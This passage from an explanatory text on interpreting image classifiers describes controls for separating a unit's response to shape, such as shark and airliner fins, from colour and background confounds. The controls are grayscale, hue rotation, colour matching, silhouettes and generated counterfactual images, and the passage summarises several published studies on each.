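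Even a good mask can leave traces of the original scene. Bubbles, ripples and reflections often lie outside the object's outline, as do an airliner's shadow and vapour trail. For the reverse test, the mask should therefore be large enough to remove them, although a large mask is risky when pasting the object elsewhere. Photographs that never contained the object provide a further check.

Some pasted scenes are also too strange to be informative. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method ignores whether an object fits the scene and can place it somewhere impossible. A shark in a living room might lower a unit's activation because the whole image is unlike anything in training. Comparing impossible scenes with unusual but possible ones, such as a shark on the deck of a boat or an airliner in a hangar, helps check for this. If the activation stays high both in these pasted images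 and in real photographs of the same kinds of scene, neither the flaws of pasting nor the choice of photographs is likely to explain it.

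## Removing, changing and matching colour

A background swap changes both the scene and its colours. If the activation of the shark and airliner unit falls when a hillside replaces the water, the unit may respond to blue or to something else about open water, such as its smooth surface. Testing colour separately requires images in which only the colour changes, or in which the colour stays and the fins disappear. The table lists four such kinds of image, with the activation that each explanation predicts.

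| Image | Keeps | Loses | If the unit responds to fins | If the unit responds to blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grayscale | Shape, texture, lightness | All hues | High | Low |
| Hue rotated | Shape, texture | The original hues | High | Low |
| Colour-matched, without fins | Colours | Fins | Low | High |
| Scrambled | Colours | All shapes | Low | High |

Grayscale and hue rotation test whether a certain colour is necessary to activate the unit, while colour-matched and scrambled images test whether that colour is enough. A unit that responds to fins and, separately, to blue would score high on all of these tests, so a researcher needs at least one of each kind.

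### Grayscale

To make a grayscale image, software replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a single number for lightness:

lightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

A watery blue pixel with the values 30, 90 and 200 gets a lightness of 85. The software then copies this number into the red, green and blue channels, because the classifier requires three channels.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested an ordinary ResNet-34 on ImageNet this way. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%, so it still recognised most objects without colour. But the effect of removing colour differs greatly between classes, as Alsallakh and colleagues measured for GoogLeNet in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*. They report the change in precision for groups of classes, where precision is the share of images assigned to a group that belong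 to it.

| Group | Change (points) | Single class | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishes | −67 | Lifeboats | −84 |
| Fruits | −60 | Tennis balls | −58 |
| Vegetables | −43 | Jack-o'-lanterns | −48 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 | Lipsticks | −42 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 | | |

The network mistook many of the grayscale foods for tableware, cookware or fungi. Such mistakes would lower recall, the share of fruits that the network recognises as fruits, so Alsallakh and colleagues may have used the term "precision" loosely. They found that the vehicles and devices in the training images came in many colours, while the lifeboats and tennis balls had a characteristic one. The network depended on the lifeboats' colour even though lifeboats also have a distinctive shape.

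If activation stays high in grayscale, the unit does not depend on blue, but it may still not be a fin detector. Grayscale preserves lightness and texture, and open water and clear sky are both smooth, so a unit that responds to large smooth areas would give the same result as one that responds to fins.

### When colour is the shared feature

A unit that responds less to grayscale images has not always learned a confound. Alsallakh and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to red objects. Their relevance score ranks it first in its layer for strawberries, followed by units that respond to dots, to bumps and to natural objects with a triangular shape. Ripe strawberries are red, as are the objects in other classes that activate the first unit, so redness is a feature these classes share. The unit's lack of response to grayscale strawberries confirms this. Redness would be a confound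 only if someone had claimed that the unit detected fruit or a fruit's shape.

The other three units may well keep responding to a grayscale strawberry that the network misclassifies. A drop in a class's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about any particular unit, and researchers have to measure the unit's activation directly.

The same question arises for sharks and airliners, because many of both are pale grey. If the unit responds to pale grey objects, it is detecting a feature they share, but that feature is not their fins. A researcher can distinguish this from a response to blue surroundings by using a mask to change the colour of the object and the background one at a time. If activation falls only when the object changes colour, the object's colour matters. If it falls only when the background changes colour, blue surroundings are the more likely cause.

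### Hue rotation and recolouring

*Hue* is a colour's position on a circle that runs from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Rotating it means adding the same angle to every pixel:

new hue = old hue + angle (subtracting 360° if the result is 360° or more)

Kihara and colleagues rotated the hues of the ImageNet test images in steps of 36°. Their ResNet-34 averaged 61.8% accuracy over the ten angles, including 0°, and about 60.5% with 0° excluded, slightly less than on grayscale images. Accuracy fell sharply at some angles, so testing a single angle could be misleading.

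In *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) recoloured images by moving the green values into the red channel, the blue values into the green and the red values into the blue, which turns strawberries blue. This is equivalent to rotating the hue by a third of the colour circle. On six datasets, networks did best on the original colours, worse on grayscale and worst on the switched colours. The order was the same for networks trained from scratch and those pretrained on ImageNet, although the pretrained networks depended less on colour. They conclude that wrong colours harm performance beyond the effect of losing the right ones.

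Converting an image to grayscale removes colour evidence, while recolouring replaces it with evidence for something else. If a unit's activation stays high in grayscale and falls when the water is turned orange, the unit may respond to fins but be inhibited by orange, so it would be wrong to conclude that the unit depends on blue.

Measuring activation at many hue angles helps show whether a unit responds to blue. If it does, its activation should fall gradually as the water turns purple and then red, and recover as the hue returns to blue. An at least equally useful test works in reverse, starting with a photograph of a desert or a sunset, without fins, and rotating the hue until the scene is blue. If activation rises as the blue appears, the unit responds to blue.

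Rotation also changes lightness. After the channel switch, the blue pixel from the grayscale example has the values 90, 200 and 30, which makes it green and raises its lightness from 85 to 148. A unit that responds more strongly to dark surroundings would be less active on the new image whatever its hue. To check for this, a researcher can convert both the original and the recoloured image to grayscale and compare the activations. Any difference in activation must then come from lightness.

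### Matching colours between two images

Colour-matched images test whether the colours alone would activate the unit. A shark photograph, for example, might be matched with a picture of a boulder, recoloured so that the boulder is the shark's grey and its surroundings are the water's blue. If the unit responds as strongly to the boulder as to the shark, it isn't responding to the shark's fins.

The simplest way to adjust the boulder picture is to shift the mean and spread of each colour channel:

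new value = (old value − old mean) × (target spread ÷ old spread) + target mean

The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. Suppose the red channel has a mean of 120 and a spread of 20 in the boulder picture, and a mean of 90 and a spread of 10 in the shark photograph. A pixel with a red value of 140 becomes

(140 − 120) × (10 ÷ 20) + 90 = 100

The pixel was one spread above the old mean, and it is now one spread above the new one.

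*Histogram matching* copies the whole distribution of values instead of just its mean and spread. If *F* is the share of an image's pixels at or below a given value, the rule is:

new value = the value *v* for which *F*(*v*) in the target image equals *F*(old value) in the old image

For example, if 84% of the boulder picture's pixels have a red value of 140 or less, then 140 becomes the value that 84% of the shark photograph's pixels do not exceed. When both distributions are bell-shaped, that value is again 100, and the two methods agree. They disagree when the target has two separate groups of values, as a dark object in bright surroundings does. Here is an example with four pixels:

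| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old image | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Target image | 50 | 60 | 200 | 210 |
| Old image after histogram matching | 50 | 60 | 200 | 210 |
| Old image after shifting mean and spread | 29 | 96 | 164 | 231 |

Shifting the mean and spread produced four values that do not occur in the target at all.

Even histogram matching can leave two images with different colours if it treats each channel separately. An image that is half pure red and half pure blue has the same red, green and blue histograms as one that is half purple and half black. In both, half the pixels have a high red value, half have a high blue value and none have any green. A researcher can detect this by comparing how often each combination of red, green and blue values occurs in the two images.

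### Why the object and background need separate matching

Matching the whole image at once can put the right colours in the wrong places. Suppose the shark has a blue value of about 100 and covers 20% of its photograph, while water with a value of about 200 covers the rest. In the comparison picture, a boulder with a value of about 150 also covers 20%, and the ground around it has a value of about 50.

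Histogram matching preserves the order of the pixels by value. The lowest 20% must become 100, and the rest must become 200. The lowest pixels in the comparison picture are all ground, so a quarter of the ground gets the shark's value, while the boulder and the rest of the ground get the water's value. The two histograms are now identical, but the boulder has almost vanished into its surroundings, and shark-coloured patches are scattered over the ground. If the unit's activation is low for this picture, that may be because the object is no longer visible.

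The solution is to use a mask for each picture and match the colours of each region separately, the boulder to the shark and the ground to the water. The two objects should also cover about the same share of the image. Otherwise the total amount of blue will differ even when both regions match perfectly, and a unit whose activation adds up over a large area will respond to the difference.

Matching can also exaggerate noise and turn smooth gradients into bands when it stretches a narrow range of values over a wider one. As with pasted backgrounds, the best comparison is an image with the same flaws. A researcher can match a second shark photograph to the colours of the first in the same way, then compare its activation with that of the boulder, which has been through the same processing but has no fins.

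### Keeping colour and destroying shape

The boulder still has its own shape, which might happen to activate the unit. Scrambled images avoid this by having no recognisable shape. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, made them by *phase scrambling*. Any image can be written as a sum of broad and fine wave patterns. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Ge and colleagues cut out the object, calculated its waves, randomised their phases and added the waves back together. The peaks no longer line up to form outlines, so the result is a cloudy pattern in the object's colours.

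They then trained one network on scrambled images, one on grayscale patches of the object's surface and one on the object's estimated depth at each point, which describes its shape without colour or texture. They tested all three on groups of ImageNet classes that they expected to be recognisable mainly by shape, texture or colour.

| Classes | Shape network | Texture network | Colour network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
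| 12 chosen for shape | 90% | 84% | 71% |
| 14 chosen for texture | 64% | 81% | 65% |
| 17 chosen for colour | 70% | 73% | 82% |

Each network did best on the classes chosen for it. The 71% in the top row is more surprising, because guessing would give about 8% and these classes included vehicles, which people mostly tell apart by shape. Colour evidently predicts the class even where people wouldn't think to use it. But these networks could learn only from colour, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it to the same extent.

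The scrambled images contain more than colour. Scrambling preserves the strength of every wave, so the images still show whether the surface was smooth or finely patterned. Preserving these strengths guarantees only that each channel's mean and spread stay the same, although Ge and colleagues describe the colour distribution as unchanged. Histogram matching after scrambling would bring the distribution closer to the original.

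Shuffling individual pixels preserves every colour, but it turns smooth water into noise. Shuffling larger patches keeps some of the smoothness but also leaves recognisable pieces of fin. If the unit stays active under both phase scrambling and pixel shuffling of a shark photograph, colour is very likely the cause. If it stays active only under phase scrambling, it may need smooth blue areas.

### The dispute over texture and shape

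All these changes alter the intended property, but they also make the image unfamiliar to the network. A well-known dispute over whether classifiers rely on texture or shape is largely about how to deal with this unfamiliarity.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed one property at a time from images. Four networks recognised objects in grayscale about as well as in colour. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on line drawings of the edges. This could mean the networks needed texture, or only that they had not been trained on such images.

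Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that look more natural but contain conflicting evidence, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. A program took the content of one picture and gave it the style of another. People and networks then sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. The score ignores answers that match neither source:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

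When an image combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, people who named one of the two classes chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. A ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a random painting did so 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mainly from the training images rather than the design of the network.

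*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the images and the experiment. The style of an elephant picture includes its colour and small pieces of its outline as well as its texture. The program also applies the style to the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. And people answered by clicking icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

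They also argue that a preference between two conflicting cues does not show how much a network depends on either. They returned to removing one property at a time, using milder changes than silhouettes. For shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. For texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and for colour, they converted the images to grayscale. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

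| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Grayscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks depend mainly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. When they tested each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately, a ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from grayscale in 94.2% of classes, and more than from smoothing in 88.0%.

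These percentages depend on how severe each change is. With the 3 by 3 grid, the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less from disrupted shape than from smoothed texture, but with the 6 by 6 grid it lost far more from disrupted shape. The 6 by 6 shuffle also adds a grid of false edges, whereas grayscale adds nothing. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects may influence the results and that no filter removes one property completely. So 94.2% is good evidence that most classes can be recognised without colour, but it does not measure how much more important shape is.

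It is also compatible with the losses that Alsallakh and colleagues found for food, since the remaining 5.8% is 58 classes. Burgert and colleagues' examples of classes that depend unusually heavily on colour include ladles and coffeepots, which have no obvious typical colour, so people may be poor at guessing which classes need a colour control. The subject of the pictures also matters. Networks trained on medical images lost much more from grayscale in most of the collections tested, and those trained on aerial and satellite images were especially sensitive to smoothing.

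*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defends comparing shape with texture but criticises the use of images in which the two conflict. In the study, 88 people were asked to identify the shape or texture in such images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on what the texture is, a network's failure to choose it is hard to interpret.

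They also object to the score because a network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Low accuracy is common. When Kim and colleagues allowed any ImageNet class as an answer instead of only the 16 categories, average accuracy was 4% for shape and 21% for texture, so the score describes a minority of the answers.

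The replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images, and gives a network partial credit when the right answer is high on its list of guesses. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on images whose shape and texture conflict. The test uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, chosen so that networks could recognise both kinds. This choice may partly explain the neutral result.

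The conflicting images remain good evidence that ordinary networks and people classify differently, but they say little about colour, because the elephant's colour comes with its skin. The results of Kihara and colleagues show why this matters. They compared an ordinary ResNet-34 with others trained in ways that raise shape bias:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy, original colours | Accuracy, grayscale |
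| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 21% | 73.9% | 62.4% |
| With painting styles added | 43% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| To resist small misleading changes | 57% | 66.0% | 49.5% |
| With guidance from event-camera data | 38% | 69.7% | 64.6% |

Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so training a network on their data should make it rely less on colour. Training with painting styles doubled the shape bias but barely changed accuracy on grayscale images. The network trained to resist misleading changes had the highest shape bias and lost the most accuracy when colour was removed. Singla and Feizi used this kind of network, so some of their spurious units may have been unusually sensitive to colour. The shark and airliner unit would still need the colour tests even if the classifier were known to have a shape bias.

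### Colours that a network infers

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) found in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* that networks can infer an object's usual colour from a grayscale photograph, much as people can tell that a banana is yellow. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten usual colours. They converted the photographs to grayscale and evened out the lightness, because yellow things, for example, tend to be lighter than blue ones. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the usual colour from the activations of each of five networks.

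The classifiers correctly identified the colour of 40 to 44% of objects, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The test objects were of kinds that the classifiers had not seen in training, so they could not have relied on memorising, for example, that bananas are yellow. For one network, DINOv2, accuracy was 48.6% before the lightness values were evened out and 43.8% afterwards. Lightness therefore provided some information about colour, but most of it came from other sources.

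To find out where the colour information came from, Chen and colleagues took pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and converted them to grayscale. A classifier trained to recover the colour in the picture did hardly better than guessing, but one trained to predict the object's usual colour still worked, and did about as well as on grayscale versions of the original pictures. The information must therefore have come from the object's appearance, such as its shape or material.

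Removing colour from the pixels thus does not remove it from the network. A unit or concept vector for "blue" could stay active on a grayscale photograph of the sea because the network recognises water and associates it with blue. It might even stay active when the water is orange. In both tests, it would appear not to depend on colour. Useful checks include a plain blue rectangle, which has colour but no object, and grayscale pictures of other things that are usually blue, such as blueberries. A fin detector should not respond to any of these.

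The experiment shows only that a linear classifier can read the usual colour from the activations, and the networks may not use it. Models that combine a network for images with one for language do seem to use it. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed five such models black-and-white line drawings of objects and asked what colour the object in the image was. Four of the models named a colour for 15 to 25% of the drawings. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, never did, and neither did people. None of the models made this mistake with abstract shapes, which have no usual colour. The error may arise in the language part, so it is weaker evidence about image classifiers, but it suggests using abstract shapes whenever a test needs colour without associations.

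### Silhouettes

Silhouettes are the strictest of these controls. They show the object in solid black and everything else in white, which removes colour, texture, inner edges and the background. If the shark and airliner unit stays highly active on silhouettes of both, neither blue nor water can be directly causing that activity.

However, classifiers are very bad at recognising silhouettes. In tests by Kihara and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-34 classified 41.4% of images correctly when every pixel was either black or white, 10.8% when only edges remained and 3.3% when only the silhouette remained. The best of their nine networks reached 5.4% on silhouettes. These scores exaggerate the weakness somewhat, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog or other close relatives that people could not tell apart by outline either. The program that removed the backgrounds may also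 have made mistakes.

But the problem extends beyond fine distinctions, since the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested did much worse than people at sorting images into only 16 broad categories. It also seems widespread. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) reports on a study in which more than 200 AI models often failed to recognise simple silhouettes. People reliably recognise a cat, for example, even from a rough outline.

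If a single unit activates highly on a silhouette, that is strong evidence that it responds to shape. Low activation is only weak evidence against this, because the unit may respond to fins only when they have some shading or texture, or the layers below it may not process such a stark image normally. Silhouettes also remove shape inside the outline, so they can't test for gills, windows, or the fins of a shark that faces the camera.

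Comparing two silhouettes is more informative than comparing a silhouette with a photograph. A researcher can erase the fins from the shark's outline and measure the activation again. Both versions are equally unlike a photograph and contain almost the same amount of black. If activation is higher with the fins, the fins are responsible, even if both activations are far below those for photographs of sharks. Erasing a similar area from the belly shows whether any change to the outline would have had the same effect, and repeating the test in white on black shows whether the unit was just responding to something dark.

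## Generated counterfactual images and matched pairs

Fins are harder to erase from a photograph of a shark than from its silhouette, because in the photograph they join the body, shade it and hide some of the water. Cutting them out leaves a hole, and pasting them onto something else leaves a seam. To change only the fins, a researcher needs a second picture that is otherwise identical. A graphics program gives the most control over this, an image generator gives less, and pairs of existing photographs give the least, though they look the most natural.

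### Rendered pairs

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) drew pictures of small ovals, rectangles or polygons, arranged in a row, a column or a ring, with clean or fuzzy edges. The 18 combinations formed 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". For the test images, they generated 1,000 random sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 combinations. A row of ovals had a partner with rectangles in the same places, so if a classifier labelled the two pictures differently, only the change in shape could be the cause.

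Three networks pretrained on photographs, with only a linear classifier added on top, and two networks trained from scratch on the drawings reached about 98% accuracy. When each class had its own colour in 99% of the training images and colours varied freely in the test pairs, the pretrained networks still scored 75%, against 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour predicted the class perfectly in training, they classified by shape about half the time.

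This result is milder than that of Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks relied almost entirely on colour in a similar situation. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that pretraining biases networks towards shape. The pretrained networks also had less opportunity to learn the shortcut because only the linear classifier on top was trained.

The pairs were also used to test concepts inside the networks. A linear classifier trained on a few classes to detect a property such as "row" recognised it in unfamiliar combinations about 75% of the time. Removing the main direction for one property from the activations usually made that property unreadable and left the others intact. But the networks' class predictions still reflected the property, so they must have depended on something besides that direction.

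Even rendered images need checking by eye. When 150 people sorted the drawings, the most common answer matched the intended class only 63% of the time, and people regularly confused clean edges with fuzzy ones.

For the shark and airliner unit, a researcher could render 3D models of both with and without fins, using the same 1,000 settings of camera, lighting and surroundings each time:

feature effect = average over all settings of (activation with fins − activation without fins)

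As with background swaps, the individual differences are worth reporting too, because the average alone would not show that a unit responds only to fins and blue together. A rendered shark may not look enough like a photograph, so low activation across all the renders is only weak evidence against a response to fins, as it is with silhouettes.

### Editing an image until a classifier's output changes

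Image generators can make similar changes to real photographs. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) introduced *counterfactual alignment*, a method in which a classifier, rather than the researcher, determines what to change in the image. The researcher then runs the edited image through a second classifier to see whether its output also changes.

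The method uses an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, *z*, and a decoder turns the list back into an image. The edit has three steps:

1. Encode the photograph and decode it again, which gives a slightly imperfect copy.
2. Calculate the gradient, which is how much the first classifier's output would change for a small change in each number in *z*.
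3. Move *z* against the gradient, in growing steps, until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Then decode the result.

As a formula, the second and third steps are:

new *z* = old *z* − step size × gradient

Because the decoder has learned what photographs look like, the result should be a plausible picture without whatever the classifier was relying on. Cohen and colleagues then run the copy and the edited image through the second classifier:

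relative change = change in second classifier's output ÷ change in first classifier's output

Suppose an edit lowers the output for "smiling" from 0.9 to 0.3 and the output for "mouth slightly open" from 0.8 to 0.35. The relative change is −0.45 ÷ −0.6 = 0.75, so the two classifiers probably rely on some of the same features. A value near 0 suggests they do not, and a negative value means the edit raised the second output.

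Cohen and colleagues applied this to classifiers for 40 attributes of faces. "Male" and "big nose" were correlated in both the training labels and the predictions, but their relative change was low. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, but their relative change was high. The correlation between two labels therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether their classifiers share features.

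The method was checked on a deliberately faulty smile detector, built by adding 0.3 times the "arched eyebrows" output to the "smiling" output. In the example photograph, the relative change between the detector and the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the edited image now showed different eyebrows.

They also tested three bird classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and measured how closely each aligned with separate classifiers for the two backgrounds. The last column gives each bird classifier's score for ranking waterbirds above landbirds, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

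| Training | Relative change, "water" | Relative change, "land" | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Extra weight on the worst combinations of bird and background | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Extra weight on images misclassified at first | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Alignment with the background was lowest for the most accurate classifier, as expected if relying on the background causes errors. The alignment values themselves are less reliable because the autoencoder had difficulty changing features in these pictures, and the background classifiers were trained on the same collection, so they may have relied partly on the birds.

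Even perfect measurements would not show whether "shark" and "airliner" share a visual feature or only a confound. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their output when they detect a beach. Adding a beach to an image lowers both outputs, so the classifiers count as aligned although they share only a confound. "Shark" and "airliner" would likewise be aligned if both relied on blue. Edited images may reveal what they share. A researcher could edit a shark photograph until the unit's activation falls, do the same with an airliner photograph, and see whether the fins or the blue disappeared.

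An autoencoder can also miss a shared feature. If it cannot generate a shark without fins, the edit will have to lower the classifier's output in some other way, and it will not show how important the fins are.

### Changing one concept at a time

An edit that follows a classifier's gradient tends to change everything the classifier relies on at once. If most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, an edit meant to remove blond hair may also remove makeup and make the face look male. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, avoid this by choosing the direction of the edit from a dictionary:

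1. CLIP represents the photograph as a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions describes that list.
2. The method changes the amount of one direction to the highest or lowest value it takes in a set of real images.
3. An image generator that has learned to draw pictures from CLIP's numbers draws the altered list. It reuses stored noise that would reproduce the original photograph exactly if nothing had changed, which helps to preserve pose and layout.

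One test used two ImageNet classes, fireboats and lifeboats. Fireboats often spray jets of water, and earlier research had found that classifiers use the jet as a shortcut. A linear classifier trained on DINOv3's activations for the ordinary training images was at least 99.6% accurate, which left almost nothing to correct. Bender and colleagues therefore strengthened the shortcut by keeping only the training fireboats for which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and the lifeboats for which it was inactive. This left 1,406 images.

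They then looked for directions that changed the classifier's answer. A simple approximation of the classifier predicted that 444 edits along the water-jet direction would change the answer, but only 109 did when they ran the generated images through the real classifier. For 92 of these, running the image through CLIP again confirmed that it had moved the intended way along the water-jet direction. Those 92 were enough to rank the direction first. A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" came second in the approximation, with 309 predicted changes, but only 4 passed both checks. So predictions made without generating an image can be very misleading.

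In the examples that Bender and colleagues selected, the jet appears or vanishes while the boat stays the same. They point out that finding the jet is a check on the method and not a discovery, because they had planted it using the same direction.

The method was less precise with freight cars and passenger cars, whose training images they had not altered. A direction labelled "tracks" passed the checks 40 times, but its edits often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails. Many of the edited images showed a view down an empty track, which the classifier labelled a freight car. Re-encoding had confirmed that the "tracks" direction moved, but could not show that everything else had stayed the same.

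### Detecting edits that change too much

A researcher can find such side effects by measuring, before and after each edit, the properties that should stay constant. The most important are the average colours inside and outside the object's mask, the background pixels, and the activations of concept vectors for likely confounds. These vectors should preferably come from a different network, because the one under study may not separate fins from water.

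As with pasted backgrounds, the comparison image should have the same flaws, so the right one is a copy of the photograph that has been through the generator without an edit. A control edit that redraws some other part of the shark shows how much the unit reacts to redrawing in general. Here are some invented measurements for one photograph:

| Measurement | Unedited copy | Fins removed, edit A | Fins removed, edit B | Belly redrawn |
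| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit's activation | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Vector for "fin" | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Vector for "open water" | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Average blue value of background | 190 | 120 | 188 | 189 |

The unit is more likely to respond to the water than to the fins. Edit A lowered the activation, but it made the water less blue as well as removing the fins. Edit B removed the fins without changing the water, and the activation hardly fell. With many photographs, a researcher can discard edits that change the background more than the control edit does, and check whether the remaining edits still lower the activation.

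An edit can often be repaired instead of discarded by pasting only the redrawn area around the fins back into the photograph, which leaves every other pixel unchanged. The join may add an edge, so the control edit should be pasted back the same way. This doesn't work for properties such as lighting that affect the whole picture.

An edit can also change too little. Patterns too faint for people to notice can alter a classifier's output, and an edit that follows a gradient may add such a pattern without removing any recognisable feature. Bender and colleagues checked for this by training a second classifier to imitate the first and testing whether the edits also changed the second classifier's answer. When they edited faces to change a classifier's answer about blond hair, the second classifier agreed with 20 to 33% of the changes that three older methods produced, compared with 83% for their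 own method and 96.5% for another called SCE.

The second check can fail too, because SCE often succeeded by painting mask-like shapes and textures onto the faces. Bender and colleagues therefore also published the edits of 16 randomly chosen photographs, including all the failures. This is useful because hand-picked examples tend to show an edit at its best.

### Comparison with heatmaps

A counterfactual image can show things that a heatmap cannot, such as a colour change across the whole picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates this with a smile detector whose training photographs had a bolder watermark on most of the smiling faces. The paper calls an edit that makes the person smile a *true* counterfactual. An edit that makes the watermark bolder without changing the mouth is a *false* counterfactual,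 and is direct evidence of a shortcut.

The main alternative in their study is SpRAy, a method that makes heatmaps for a whole dataset and sorts them into clusters. Ideally, one cluster contains the images that the classifier recognises by the mouth and another those it recognises by the watermark. They tried SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets, and in four versions they could not separate images with the confound from images without it. These included both versions in which the confound was a person's gender, which has no single location in an image. For some of the other versions, the method needed so much adjustment that they doubt someone who did not already know the confound could have found it.

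The study compares methods of correcting a biased classifier. It does not compare the two as detectors, because it did not include the same test on counterfactual images. The counterfactual method adds false counterfactuals to the training images with their original labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore the change. This method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine versions. For a detector of blond hair, it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, while the next best method reached 78.6%.

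This indirectly supports counterfactual images, because edits that missed the shortcut would not have helped to correct it. The competing methods had labels for the confound, which the counterfactual method did not need, but the counterfactual method had the advantage of an unbiased classifier that evaluated every edit in place of a human expert. It also needed the most computation and brought no improvement on one of the two tumour datasets. Bender helped develop the method, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

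### Testing against the hardest alternatives

Neuroscientists have the same problem with the brain. A region that responds strongly to pictures of surfing may be responding to water, to people or to a certain pose. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, built a system called BrainTRACE to tell these apart. It uses a network that predicts how each small volume of a person's brain, called a voxel, will respond to a new image. For each of 260 concepts, a language model writes the descriptions and editing instructions, and an image generator makes three kinds of picture from them:

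| Kind of image | Example for "text" | Equivalent for fins | Training images per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Sign with writing | Shark with fins | 200 |
| Counterfactual | Same sign with shapes in place of writing | Same shark without fins | 400–500 |
| Semantic negative | Sketch | Jellyfish in open water | 80–100 |

The system creates the counterfactuals by making ten different edits of each of 50 positive images. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then checks that the concept is absent, and the system discards the images that fail.

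BrainTRACE compares each positive image with whichever of its edits produces the highest response. If a shark with fins scores 10 and three edits without fins score 2, 3 and 7, the difference is 10 − 7 = 3, whereas using the average of the edits would give 10 − 4 = 6. Using the highest-scoring edit is more informative because that edit may show what else drives the response. However, it slightly understates the difference, since the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. BrainTRACE also compares the positives with the ten semantic negatives that produce the highest responses, and averages the two differences into a specificity score.

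When Golbari and colleagues chose brain regions by activation alone, 73.4% of the concepts in one person failed this test on new images and 26.6% passed. When they chose by specificity, 23% failed and 38.7% passed. BrainTRACE did not propose a region for the remaining 38%. Among the concepts for which it did propose one, about 37% still failed.

The method selects regions by the same kind of score that is later used to evaluate them, so an improvement was expected. Brain responses measured in a scanner also showed an improvement. For the 50 highest-scoring concepts, the average advantage of positives over semantic negatives in those data was 0.71, compared with 0.27 for an earlier activation-based method.

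The remaining failures often involved broad properties such as sky, reflections and lighting contrast. In many of these cases, the semantic negatives still contained the property they were supposed to lack. This problem could also affect the shark and airliner unit, because sky and reflections are among its most likely confounds. Measuring the amount of sky or blue directly would be safer than relying on a vision-language model to detect either.

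### Pairs matched from existing images

A researcher who doesn't trust generated images can look for pairs that already exist. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) uses such pairs to test whether networks represent the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. It also studies nine other changes, such as clean to dirty, mostly in photographs.

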